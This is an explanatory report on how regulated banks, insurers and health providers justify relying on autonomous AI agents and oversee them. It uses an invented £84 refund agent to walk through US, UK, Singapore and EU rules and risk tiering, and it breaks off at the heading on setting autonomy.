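# How regulated firms establish trust in autonomous AI agents and oversee them

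## What autonomous agents are and whose trust a regulated firm needs

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through software tools, with a person approving some of the steps or none. Banks, insurers, health providers and other organisations that work under a public authority's rules have begun to give agents tasks that used to require an employee's decision, such as paying a claim, changing a customer's record or refusing a request. A firm that does this (the deploying firm, whether it built or bought the agent) keeps its duties to its customers and to its supervisor, the public authority that examines it. It therefore needs grounds for relying on the agent and needs people to oversee it, and outsiders must be able to inspect both the grounds and the oversight.

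### From scoring to acting

Financial firms have used predictive models for decades. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market study from the US non-profit FinRegLab, describes typical ones as narrow and mostly static. A model that screens payments for fraud returns a risk score or an approve/deny label, gives the same output for the same inputs, and doesn't change until developers update it with newer data. Generative models, which produce text or code, sample from probability distributions, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Partly for that reason, many financial firms first introduced them as "copilots", meaning that the model drafts and an employee takes the final action.

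An agent is given a goal and selects the steps, which software then carries out. Trading bots have executed transactions without a person for years, but within set bounds and by steps that programmers fixed in advance. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes agents by their scope: earlier systems automated a rule or a prediction, while agents can take part in the whole workflow, from gathering information to executing a decision and monitoring what follows.

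Sellers and users apply the word "agent" loosely. Quick and colleagues found it used for advice chatbots that cannot act, and Mills found it used for old rules-based workflows. Mills also separates automation from autonomy. If a bank already assessed loan applications automatically and now uses an AI model in that process, its staff's work has not changed. Judging a system by what it may do without a person is more reliable than going by its label, and it greatly changes how one reads adoption figures.

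### One refund, step by step

This section and later ones use an invented example of a bank's agent that decides refund claims. A customer writes in the bank's app that a hotel charged her £84 twice. The bank's software sends the model her message with standing instructions, which include the refund policy, a list of available tools and a limit of £100 per claim. The model drafts a plan to find both charges, check that neither is a temporary hold that the hotel will release, look for earlier claims from her, and apply the policy.

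The model then makes tool calls, which are structured messages that name a function and supply its inputs, such as an account number and a date range. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model works from at the next step. Suppose the search returns one settled charge and one with an unclear status. The model can add a query to the card network that was not in the plan, and the reply confirms that both charges settled. The model then calls the payment tool with an amount, an account and a reason code. The payment software checks that the agent has permission to pay and that £84 is under the ceiling, then moves the money. Finally, the system records the request, each call and its result, the policy version in force, the payment reference and the explanation sent to the customer.

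If the bank withdraws the payment permission, the same model becomes a drafting assistant whose recommendation a clerk accepts or rejects. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on its model, tools and permissions together. Mills likewise ties a system's regulatory significance to its permissions, its freedom to decide alone and the points at which a person must approve its actions.

### Trust and the people who need it

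Trust here means justified reliance. The bank relies on the refund agent when it lets the agent pay without checking each payment. That reliance is justified if the bank's evidence about the agent is strong enough given the harm an error would do. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent: whether it pays valid claims, refuses invalid ones and stays within its limits. A firm can leave a sound agent idle because nobody has collected the evidence for it, or rely widely on a faulty one because its explanations read well. Trust is also specific to a task, so evidence that justifies relying on an agent for £84 refunds does little to justify relying on it for mortgage applications.

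People often rely on AI with little evidence that it is trustworthy. In research for Mills, around 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few knew that the formal routes to redress would not apply. Firms can also rely on their suppliers with little evidence. In a UK survey, 81% of respondents relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about the security of third-party AI systems, and only 24% claimed a deep understanding of those systems, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. A supplier's assurance is some evidence, but the supplier has a commercial interest in giving it.

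Several parties must be satisfied before a firm can deploy an agent, and they see very different information. The refund bank's board sees total refunds paid, losses, complaints and incidents. It sets how much risk the bank will take and rarely reads a case file. The second line, the risk and compliance staff who oversee the business units that use the agent, does most of the detailed checking. These staff can examine test results, individual records and the supplier's contract, but often not the supplier's model.

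The supervisor can ask for the bank's information and compare it with other banks', but it depends heavily on what the bank wrote down. The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their areas, and Mills expects those executives to need evidence that they took reasonable steps in automated environments too. An insurer that covers the agent's mistakes works from the bank's disclosures, any test reports and past claims. The customer sees the least, only a payment or a refusal, a reason, and perhaps a way to complain. A patient whose health insurer's agent refuses a treatment is in the same position with more to lose, and cannot tell whether the agent misread the medical file.

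These parties also worry about different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial firms, AI vendors and authorities. Among the authorities, 41% rated consumer protection and bias a top risk, compared with 21% of vendors. The most common view among authorities, held by 38%, was that the regulated institution has primary responsibility for AI. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed, and both groups more often preferred to decide responsibility case by case. The same evidence is therefore unlikely to satisfy everyone. A supplier's benchmark score may reassure a business unit but will not help a customer who wants to know why the bank refused her claim.

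### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Most firms first tell all of these parties that a person remains involved, which can mean two quite different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. For example, a clerk reads the refund agent's proposal and releases the £84. With a human on the loop, the agent pays by itself while a person watches it work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The practical ability is harder to provide. If a team leader only receives a report on Monday about the weekend's refunds, nobody was on the loop, because nobody was watching who could have stopped the payments.

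Mills sets out a finer scale of five human roles. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant guides it while it leads the work and makes recommendations. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, which is the simplest form of human-in-the-loop control. An observer monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits, which counts as human-on-the-loop control only if the observer can also intervene in time. Mills expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks the most and to keep stronger controls where an action is costly or material to a customer. Mills also warns that review weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or accept the model's output too readily.

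Practitioners have not agreed on how far the phrase "human in the loop" still applies. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some members thought that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. One argued that errors may become so numerous and varied that firms will need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, as well as its outputs. Another cautioned against definitions specific to one sector, because AI suppliers sell the same tools to many sectors.

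### Why the older methods strain

Banks already use model risk management for models whose errors cost money. They list these models, validate them and monitor them. Classical validation treats a model as a function, *y = f(x)*. The validator holds *f* fixed, feeds in cases with known outcomes, and studies how the inputs *x* map to the outputs *y*. This works well for a credit score, because *x* is a known set of fields and *y* is a number.

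An agent's action at step *t* looks more like *aₜ = f(g, hₜ, P)*, where *g* is the goal and instructions, *hₜ* is everything that has happened so far in the case, and *P* is the set of tools and permissions. Each tool's result is added to the history and so affects the next action, and *f* may give different answers on different runs. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of six steps has 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences for a single customer claim. The bank can also change the agent's behaviour without changing the model, by raising the ceiling to £500, rewriting the refund policy or adding a tool. Suppliers can change the model too, and consortium members at the Bank of England meeting complained that these updates often arrive at short notice.

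Checking an agent's parts one at a time is less informative than it seems. If each of six steps went right 99% of the time, independently, and no step repaired another's mistake, only about 94% of claims would go through without a fault. Real steps are not independent, and Quick and colleagues have their interactions in mind when they caution that validating each component in isolation may not give a full picture. This caution is compatible with the consortium member's call to monitor components, because a tester needs to see the whole agent at work before release, while an operator who sees a bad refund needs to find the step that caused it.

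Firms described much the same difficulty to the Bank of England in late 2025 at three roundtables, one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global systemically important banks, and one for insurers. Several participants said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They said that understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex systems. Agents also made it harder to rely on a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of the broader system.

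Participants at all three roundtables nevertheless supported the existing framework of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, and did not ask for new rules. They liked that the framework sets out principles and outcomes and leaves firms room to innovate, and several called the PRA's 2023 statement on model risk management pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific guidance. Most also saw no need for a new sandbox (a time-limited arrangement for testing a product under a regulator's supervision) at the Bank, because the FCA already offers testing schemes.

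The firms' endorsement of the framework is weak evidence that the framework is adequate, because they were talking to their own supervisor, the Bank's summary gives no counts beyond "several" and "most", and any firm has reasons to prefer broad principles to detailed rules. Their account of which methods are failing is stronger evidence, since it concerns their own controls and does not make them look especially good. The endorsement also does not mean that firms everywhere are content. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 69% of financial firms ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority. The two findings may be compatible, at least in Britain, where respondents to the Mills review wanted the existing regime left in place and explained. The FCA has since moved in this direction with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a November statement of what it expects from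 financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Roundtable participants also disagreed about whether the second line's caution, which may be delaying deployment, was excessive. The Bank of England summary gives two possible causes, which call for different remedies: a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Delaying a good agent because reviewers lack the skill to judge it is unnecessary, but the delay is justified if the evidence for the agent is thin.

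Other delays had little to do with how agents behave. Suppliers did not always know what a regulated customer must put in a contract, and data protection assessments took time. International firms had to reconcile the UK approach with the EU's AI Act and with US model risk guidance that regulators have since replaced. Some participants expected switching suppliers to get harder once agents were built into a firm's core processes.

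### How far deployment has gone

The most detailed recent figures for finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported in October that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

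The headline shrinks once one asks what the agents may do. The overlapping answers were:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

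A system that only supports decisions would not count as an agent under the definition used here, so 46% is probably a better estimate than 80%, though even that figure may include conventional automation under a newer name. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The invented refund agent does two of those three things, so it would be well ahead of ordinary practice. 凤凰网 reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

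The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of financial firms worldwide were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still in pilots and 23% at more mature stages. Adoption was higher among fintech companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). The 52% is hard to compare with the British 80% because the two surveys asked different populations different questions. Both rely on firms' own reports, and the British sample is small. Still, both surveys found that adoption is widespread but firms delegate little to the agents. This is close to Gong's near-term prediction of "bounded autonomy", which consists of supervised copilots, monitoring systems and tightly constrained execution.

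Firms have adopted controls less evenly than they have adopted agents. DIGIT reported that 94% of the firms that fully completed the British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic system reviews or tests for data leakage.

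## Finding out which rules apply to an agent

Few laws deal with AI agents, but a bank that uses one to pay refunds is still subject to many laws on payments. The payment laws matter more because they apply whichever tool the bank uses, while many of the documents about agentic AI are not binding. A compliance officer who starts with the AI documents can easily conclude, wrongly, that no rules apply yet.

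### From the activity to the technology

Finding the applicable rules works better if the firm starts with what the agent will do. The firm first describes the agent's task in legal terms, since "answering customer messages" may legally count as giving investment advice, deciding a complaint or prescribing a drug. It then finds out who may lawfully do that, and whether a firm or an individual must hold the licence. Next, it identifies the general duties that apply whatever tool is used, such as meeting time limits, giving reasons for a refusal and protecting personal data. Finally, it turns to texts written about AI and checks whether each one is binding and, separately, whether it covers this agent.

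Rules and guidance vary in how binding they are. Courts and authorities can enforce a statute or a regulation. A supervisory expectation is not law, but an examiner can criticise a bank for falling short of it. Some guidance carries less weight than that, and there is no penalty for ignoring a voluntary framework. Such a framework can still matter after an accident, when a firm has to argue that its precautions were reasonable and the other side can point to published precautions it didn't take.

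### United States banks

From 2011, American banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text jointly. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines "models" fairly narrowly, as complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

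In a footnote, the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other AI models. A system that combines both kinds is therefore only partly covered. If an agent consults a fraud score before paying, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that uses the score and makes the payment. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance omits. The bank is therefore still responsible for controlling its agents, but it lacks the shared method that the guidance provides for covered models. That method generally includes validation before first use, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes.

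SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote still allows supervisors to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The OCC sent the new guidance to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded older material, including the model risk booklet in the examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The OCC said in the 2026 bulletin that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. As of July, that request was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

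On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The title comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The OCC applies the new term to the technologies that the old one covered, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even a modest customer-service agent and doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

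The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; legal compliance; model risk management; human controls (in the loop and on the loop) |
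| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; the same human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

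None of this creates an expectation for banks. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against the document, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate appetite for it. The wording is permissive throughout. For example, a bank's controls "could" tighten as the consequences of an agent's failure grow.

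Banks will probably still read the OCC's framework closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the framework sets no enforceable standard but shows what examiners may consider. A bank that knows an examiner may ask who can suspend an agent has good reason to prepare an answer. The note also repeats the OCC's reminder that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. However, an agent's speed and opacity can make it harder to see how a requirement applies or to notice a breach.

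It is less certain how strictly examiners will enforce the rules. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the two agencies finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far back they may look. An agent that wrongly refuses thousands of small refunds could hurt customers badly while costing the bank little, so examiners might overlook its faults unless they also broke a consumer law.

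Banking regulators had nevertheless begun raising AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that by October three top US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

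A bank also has to check which authority examines it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that buys its agent should also track a proposal on supplier risk from four federal agencies. The proposal was still open for comment in November, so it was not yet in force (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*).

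### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

British authorities have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In an April letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, called the Bank's approach "technology-agnostic". The Bank's main text on models is SS1/23, a statement the PRA published in 2023. Its principles focus on outcomes but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The statement formally covers banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with internal models, so some smaller banks fall outside it.

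Unlike SR 26-2, SS1/23 has no exclusion for agents and is a supervisory expectation, so a bank within its scope that ignores it can expect criticism from the PRA. The PRA has made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. Last October it met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how the principles in SS1/23 apply to AI, including the independent validation of models and their monitoring in use. Firms therefore learn some of what the principles mean in practice by talking to their supervisor, and a smaller firm or a new entrant may find these conversations hard to follow.

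The FCA, which supervises how firms treat customers, has taken a similar approach. Its Mills Review creates no duties. Banking Dive reported that Mills expects the risk to change as AI moves from recommending to acting, with harm spreading beyond single firms to the whole system, and that the FCA will adapt its framework accordingly. The FCA's November statement on agentic AI explains more fully what it expects of firms, but the binding rules are still the general ones, including the Senior Managers Regime.

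Singapore has written more specifically about agents, in a text that binds no one. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority developed a governance framework for organisations in any sector that build or buy agents. The launch announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), sets out four areas of guidance:

- choosing suitable uses and limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment;
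- defining significant checkpoints at which a person must approve;
- applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and access only to approved services;
- informing and training the people who use the agent.

The authority calls the framework a living document and revised it to version 1.5 in May, four months after its launch. A firm elsewhere can use it as a checklist, but following it does not protect the firm if it breaches local law.

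The European Union's AI Act is a regulation with penalties. Its strictest general requirements apply to uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. AI in many medical devices is also high-risk. A firm that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already in financial law.

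These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has deferred them. In November 2025, the European Commission originally proposed allowing a delay until December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. A firm should take the final dates from the amended text in the EU's Official Journal, since older compliance calendars still show August 2026. The deferral doesn't change other laws, so a bank whose agent assesses loan applicants in Spain must still obey consumer credit and data protection law.

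Guidance from international bodies binds a firm only if the firm's national authority adopts it. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators, issued an AI toolkit in May 2026, and the Financial Stability Board is working on sound practices for AI in finance. Such guidance is more useful for guessing what a national authority will require next year than for finding out what it requires now.

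### Health care

In medicine, who holds the licence can by itself determine whether an agent may perform a task. A bank's authorisation belongs to the firm, which may carry out the authorised activity through clerks or software. US law, however, reserves prescribing for individually licensed professionals. An agent can draft a prescription renewal for a physician to check and sign under this arrangement, but if it renews the prescription alone, no licence holder has approved it.

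The federal government has traditionally regulated medical technology while the states oversee medical professionals, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026). An AI prescriber involves both levels of government because it looks like a device and also does a professional's job. Utah handled the state side through a regulatory sandbox, in which officials waived state law so that a company called Doctronic could pilot AI prescription renewals. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

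A state can waive only its own law, however. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for AI that directly affects medical care or decisions, and some experts believe this includes Doctronic's system. The company's executives say the system is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports a clinician's decisions if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That exemption seems unlikely to cover an agent that acts with no clinician present. As of the July report, the FDA's treatment of autonomous prescribing was still an open question, so a hospital that wants to copy Utah would be unwise to rely on a state waiver alone.

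California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, bars health insurers from using an AI tool to deny care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves that decision to a licensed clinician. An insurer there could let an agent gather the records and approve a request, but not refuse one as medically unnecessary.

### Whether principles are enough

Regulators and firms disagree about whether general principles can govern agents or whether agents need their own rules. The best evidence for principles comes from SR 11-7, the guidance that American agencies have just withdrawn. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that SR 11-7 led to heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and that banks and the OCC came to think it was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC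 had to clarify that its guidance did not require those banks to validate their models every year. If guidance on fairly stable models could turn into a rigid annual routine, a detailed rulebook for agents might be obsolete soon after firms had finished complying with it.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* reads SR 26-2 similarly. It argues that the agencies left agents out partly because the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks must govern agents regardless. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. There is some support for this view from Britain, where many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper told the authorities that existing regulation was not a barrier to responsible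 adoption. However, those responses do not show whether the rules protect customers.

One argument for specific rules is firms' own uncertainty. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, along with large gaps in standard insurance policies. The percentage is less informative than it looks, because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021. A stronger argument is that a firm that interprets a principle too generously saves money, while the harm falls on customers who cannot inspect its agent and may never learn that it made a mistake. A rule like California's leaves much less to the firm's interpretation. It also will not become obsolete when the model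 changes, because it specifies who must decide and does not address how the software works.

Some American politicians want to go further than the agencies. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal regulators, who spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

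That last demand concerns enforcement, which people often confuse with detail. Vague principles can still be enforced, as in Britain, where a supervisor can tell a bank that its interpretation is not good enough. SR 26-2 is general and has no direct consequences, while the OCC's framework is fairly detailed but equally unenforceable. Adding detail to either would not by itself make a careless bank change its behaviour. British experience is therefore a poor argument for the American arrangement, because the British approach depends on a power that the US agencies have chosen to restrict.

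Principles probably work better for technical methods, such as how many test cases an agent needs or which software should monitor it, because the answers depend on the use and change quickly. Specific rules are better suited to protections that do not depend on the technology, such as a customer's right to reasons, a deadline for correcting an error or a decision that only a qualified person may make. Neither side has offered evidence that would settle the matter, such as a comparison of customer harm under the two approaches. The authorities have also left the question open. Breeden and Woods promised to keep under review whether "further action or guardrails" might be needed, and sources told Anand and colleagues that some jurisdictions may issue more formal guidance.

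### The refund agent's rules

Suppose that the invented refund agent works for a British bank, and that the customer whose hotel charged her £84 twice paid by debit card. The rules that apply to her refund depend partly on whether she agreed to both charges. If she agreed to only one, the second is an unauthorised payment under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank must then normally return the money by the end of the next business day after it learns of the problem, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them. If she approved both charges by mistake, the bank is handling a dispute with the hotel, and the card network's rules govern whether it can recover the money. When the agent sorts her message into one of these groups, it is making a legal classification, and the bank's refund policy cannot override the result. An instruction to wait a week in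 case the hotel corrects its error might be sensible in a dispute but unlawful for an unauthorised payment.

The bank is already licensed to provide payment services, and it does not need another licence to let software make the decision. This could change if the agent's supplier began to hold or transfer customers' money itself.

Several general duties apply to a refusal. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires the bank to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which covers the wording of the refusal as well as the decision. If the customer replies that the refusal is unfair, her message is probably a complaint. The bank must then respond by a deadline (usually 15 business days for payment services), and she may be able to take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The agent must therefore recognise a complaint even when she does not use the word. Data protection law adds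 safeguards when a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, including the right to contest it and to obtain human intervention. Whether refusing £84 is "significant" is arguable, and may depend on the customer's circumstances. The bank could avoid that question by giving every refused customer a way to reach a person.

The texts about AI add comparatively little. If SS1/23 covers the bank, the bank should decide whether the agent counts as a model and record its reasons. The FCA's statement helps the bank interpret the general duties, and Singapore's framework is an optional checklist. Even if the bank has customers in Ireland, refund decisions are not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. An agent that also assessed those customers for an overdraft would be high-risk.

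An American national bank would ask the same questions in the same order but get different answers. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a reported error, or up to 90 days for a debit card purchase like hers if the bank provisionally credits the customer. SR 26-2 does not cover the agent, though it may cover a fraud score that the agent consults. An OCC examiner may work through the sixteen components but cannot treat them as requirements.

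Either bank should write down each rule with its status, the part of the agent's behaviour it constrains, and when someone last checked it. For example, the entry for the next-business-day refund would point to the instruction about temporary holds, so that anyone editing that instruction knows which law the change could break. No entry will justify the £100 limit on each claim, because none of these rules sets a limit.

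## Deciding how much the agent may do alone

The bank must decide for itself what the refund agent may do without a clerk, including its £100 ceiling. The choice is easier to defend if the bank follows a set order and decides on autonomy last, because a team that starts with the autonomy it wants can usually find a harm rating to justify it. The bank first writes down what the agent is for and what it must never do. It then rates the harm a failure could cause, places the use in a risk tier (a class of uses that are controlled equally strictly), and sets the autonomy that the tier allows.

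### Purpose, harm and tier

A firm can't rate how serious an agent's failure would be if the agent's duties are open-ended, so it first defines the agent's purpose in writing. The OCC's framework for examiners doesn't bind banks, but it suggests what to include. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may record what the agent should and should not do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person may need to review its work or suspend it.

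The statement for the invented refund agent might say that the agent decides claims about duplicate card charges. It may read the customer's transactions and earlier claims, query the card network, and refund the card that made the payment. It may not pay any other account, change contact details or close a complaint. A clerk takes over if the claim exceeds £100, the evidence conflicts or the message suggests fraud. The exclusions matter most where a tool can do more than the task needs. The tool that adds a refund note to a customer's record, for example, may also be able to change her address. The firm also needs clerks available for these handovers, because the legal deadline for returning an unauthorised payment keeps running while a claim waits.

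The bank then rates the harm. Morrison Foerster's summary lists nine factors a bank could consider, each of which raises a question about the refund agent.

| Factor | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | A customer gets £84 back or goes without it |
| Reversibility | The bank can pay a wrongly refused claim later, but may not recover money a customer has spent |
| Customer and financial impact | Small for one claim, large if an error repeats across thousands |
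| Autonomy | The agent pays without a clerk's approval |
| Data sensitivity | Card records can reveal a customer's health, religion or movements |
| Explainability | Staff may be unable to work out why the agent refused |
| Provenance | A supplier built the model, and the bank knows little about how |
| Permission scope | The agent can move money |
| Interdependencies | The agent relies on the card network's data, and other systems rely on its refund records |

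Autonomy is an awkward item on this list because the rating is supposed to determine how much autonomy the agent gets. The current version of Singapore's framework, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests a solution. It separates factors that affect the severity of a failure from factors that affect its likelihood. Severity depends on how much error the task tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, and the scope and reversibility of its actions. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on an external provider. A bank can therefore set the tier by severity alone, assuming no human oversight, and use the likelihood factors to choose the human role. This also prevents a team from claiming a low tier because it has a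 reviewer, who may turn out to approve everything.

Singapore's first step, to "assess and bound the risks upfront", combines rating an agent's risk with limiting it. If a proposed agent's risk is rated too high, the firm can remove a tool, withdraw write access or give the agent a fixed procedure, then rate it again. IMDA also asks whether the task needs an agent at all, since ordinary rule-following software serves some tasks better. The bank might find that fixed rules can settle most duplicate charges, leaving the agent only the claims with unclear evidence.

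The OCC gives an illustrative method for sorting agents into tiers, and one of IMDA's case studies shows tiers in use. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its internal IT helpdesk software with an agent. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier at Dayos | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
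|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the requester confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Account-code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

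Dayos tiered the requests, so a single agent has different autonomy for different actions. That suits the refund agent, which could pay a clear £84 duplicate alone but only prepare a £400 claim for a clerk. But the company's lowest tier is less safe than its label suggests. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the first reset went to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read. Asking the requester to confirm would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. Dayos rated each request by its ordinary case, when a tier should reflect the worst plausible case. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence costs but no error rate, so it shows that a firm can run such a scheme, but not how well the tiers were drawn.

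### Why consequence matters more than sophistication

The OCC suggests ranking AI systems by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much power to decide and act the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. The most advanced model therefore does not necessarily need the strictest controls. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

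A crude script with no AI that refunds every customer whose message contains the words "charged twice" could empty the refund budget overnight, because its output is a payment. A far better model that drafts replies for clerks may misread the same messages, but its output is text, so a clerk has a chance to catch the error before any money moves. A better model also makes mistakes less often, but it doesn't reduce how much one mistake can cost. If the bank tiered agents by sophistication, it would have to move the agent to a stricter tier whenever the supplier released an improved model, even if the payment limit stayed the same.

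Sophistication still matters because complex tasks and systems are harder to predict, which is why IMDA counts them towards likelihood. More capable models can also use broader tools, such as control of a whole computer, which IMDA notes lets an agent do anything a person can do with a screen and keyboard. The bank should then raise the tier because the agent can reach more, and should do the same for a weaker model with the same tool.

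### Setting autonomy

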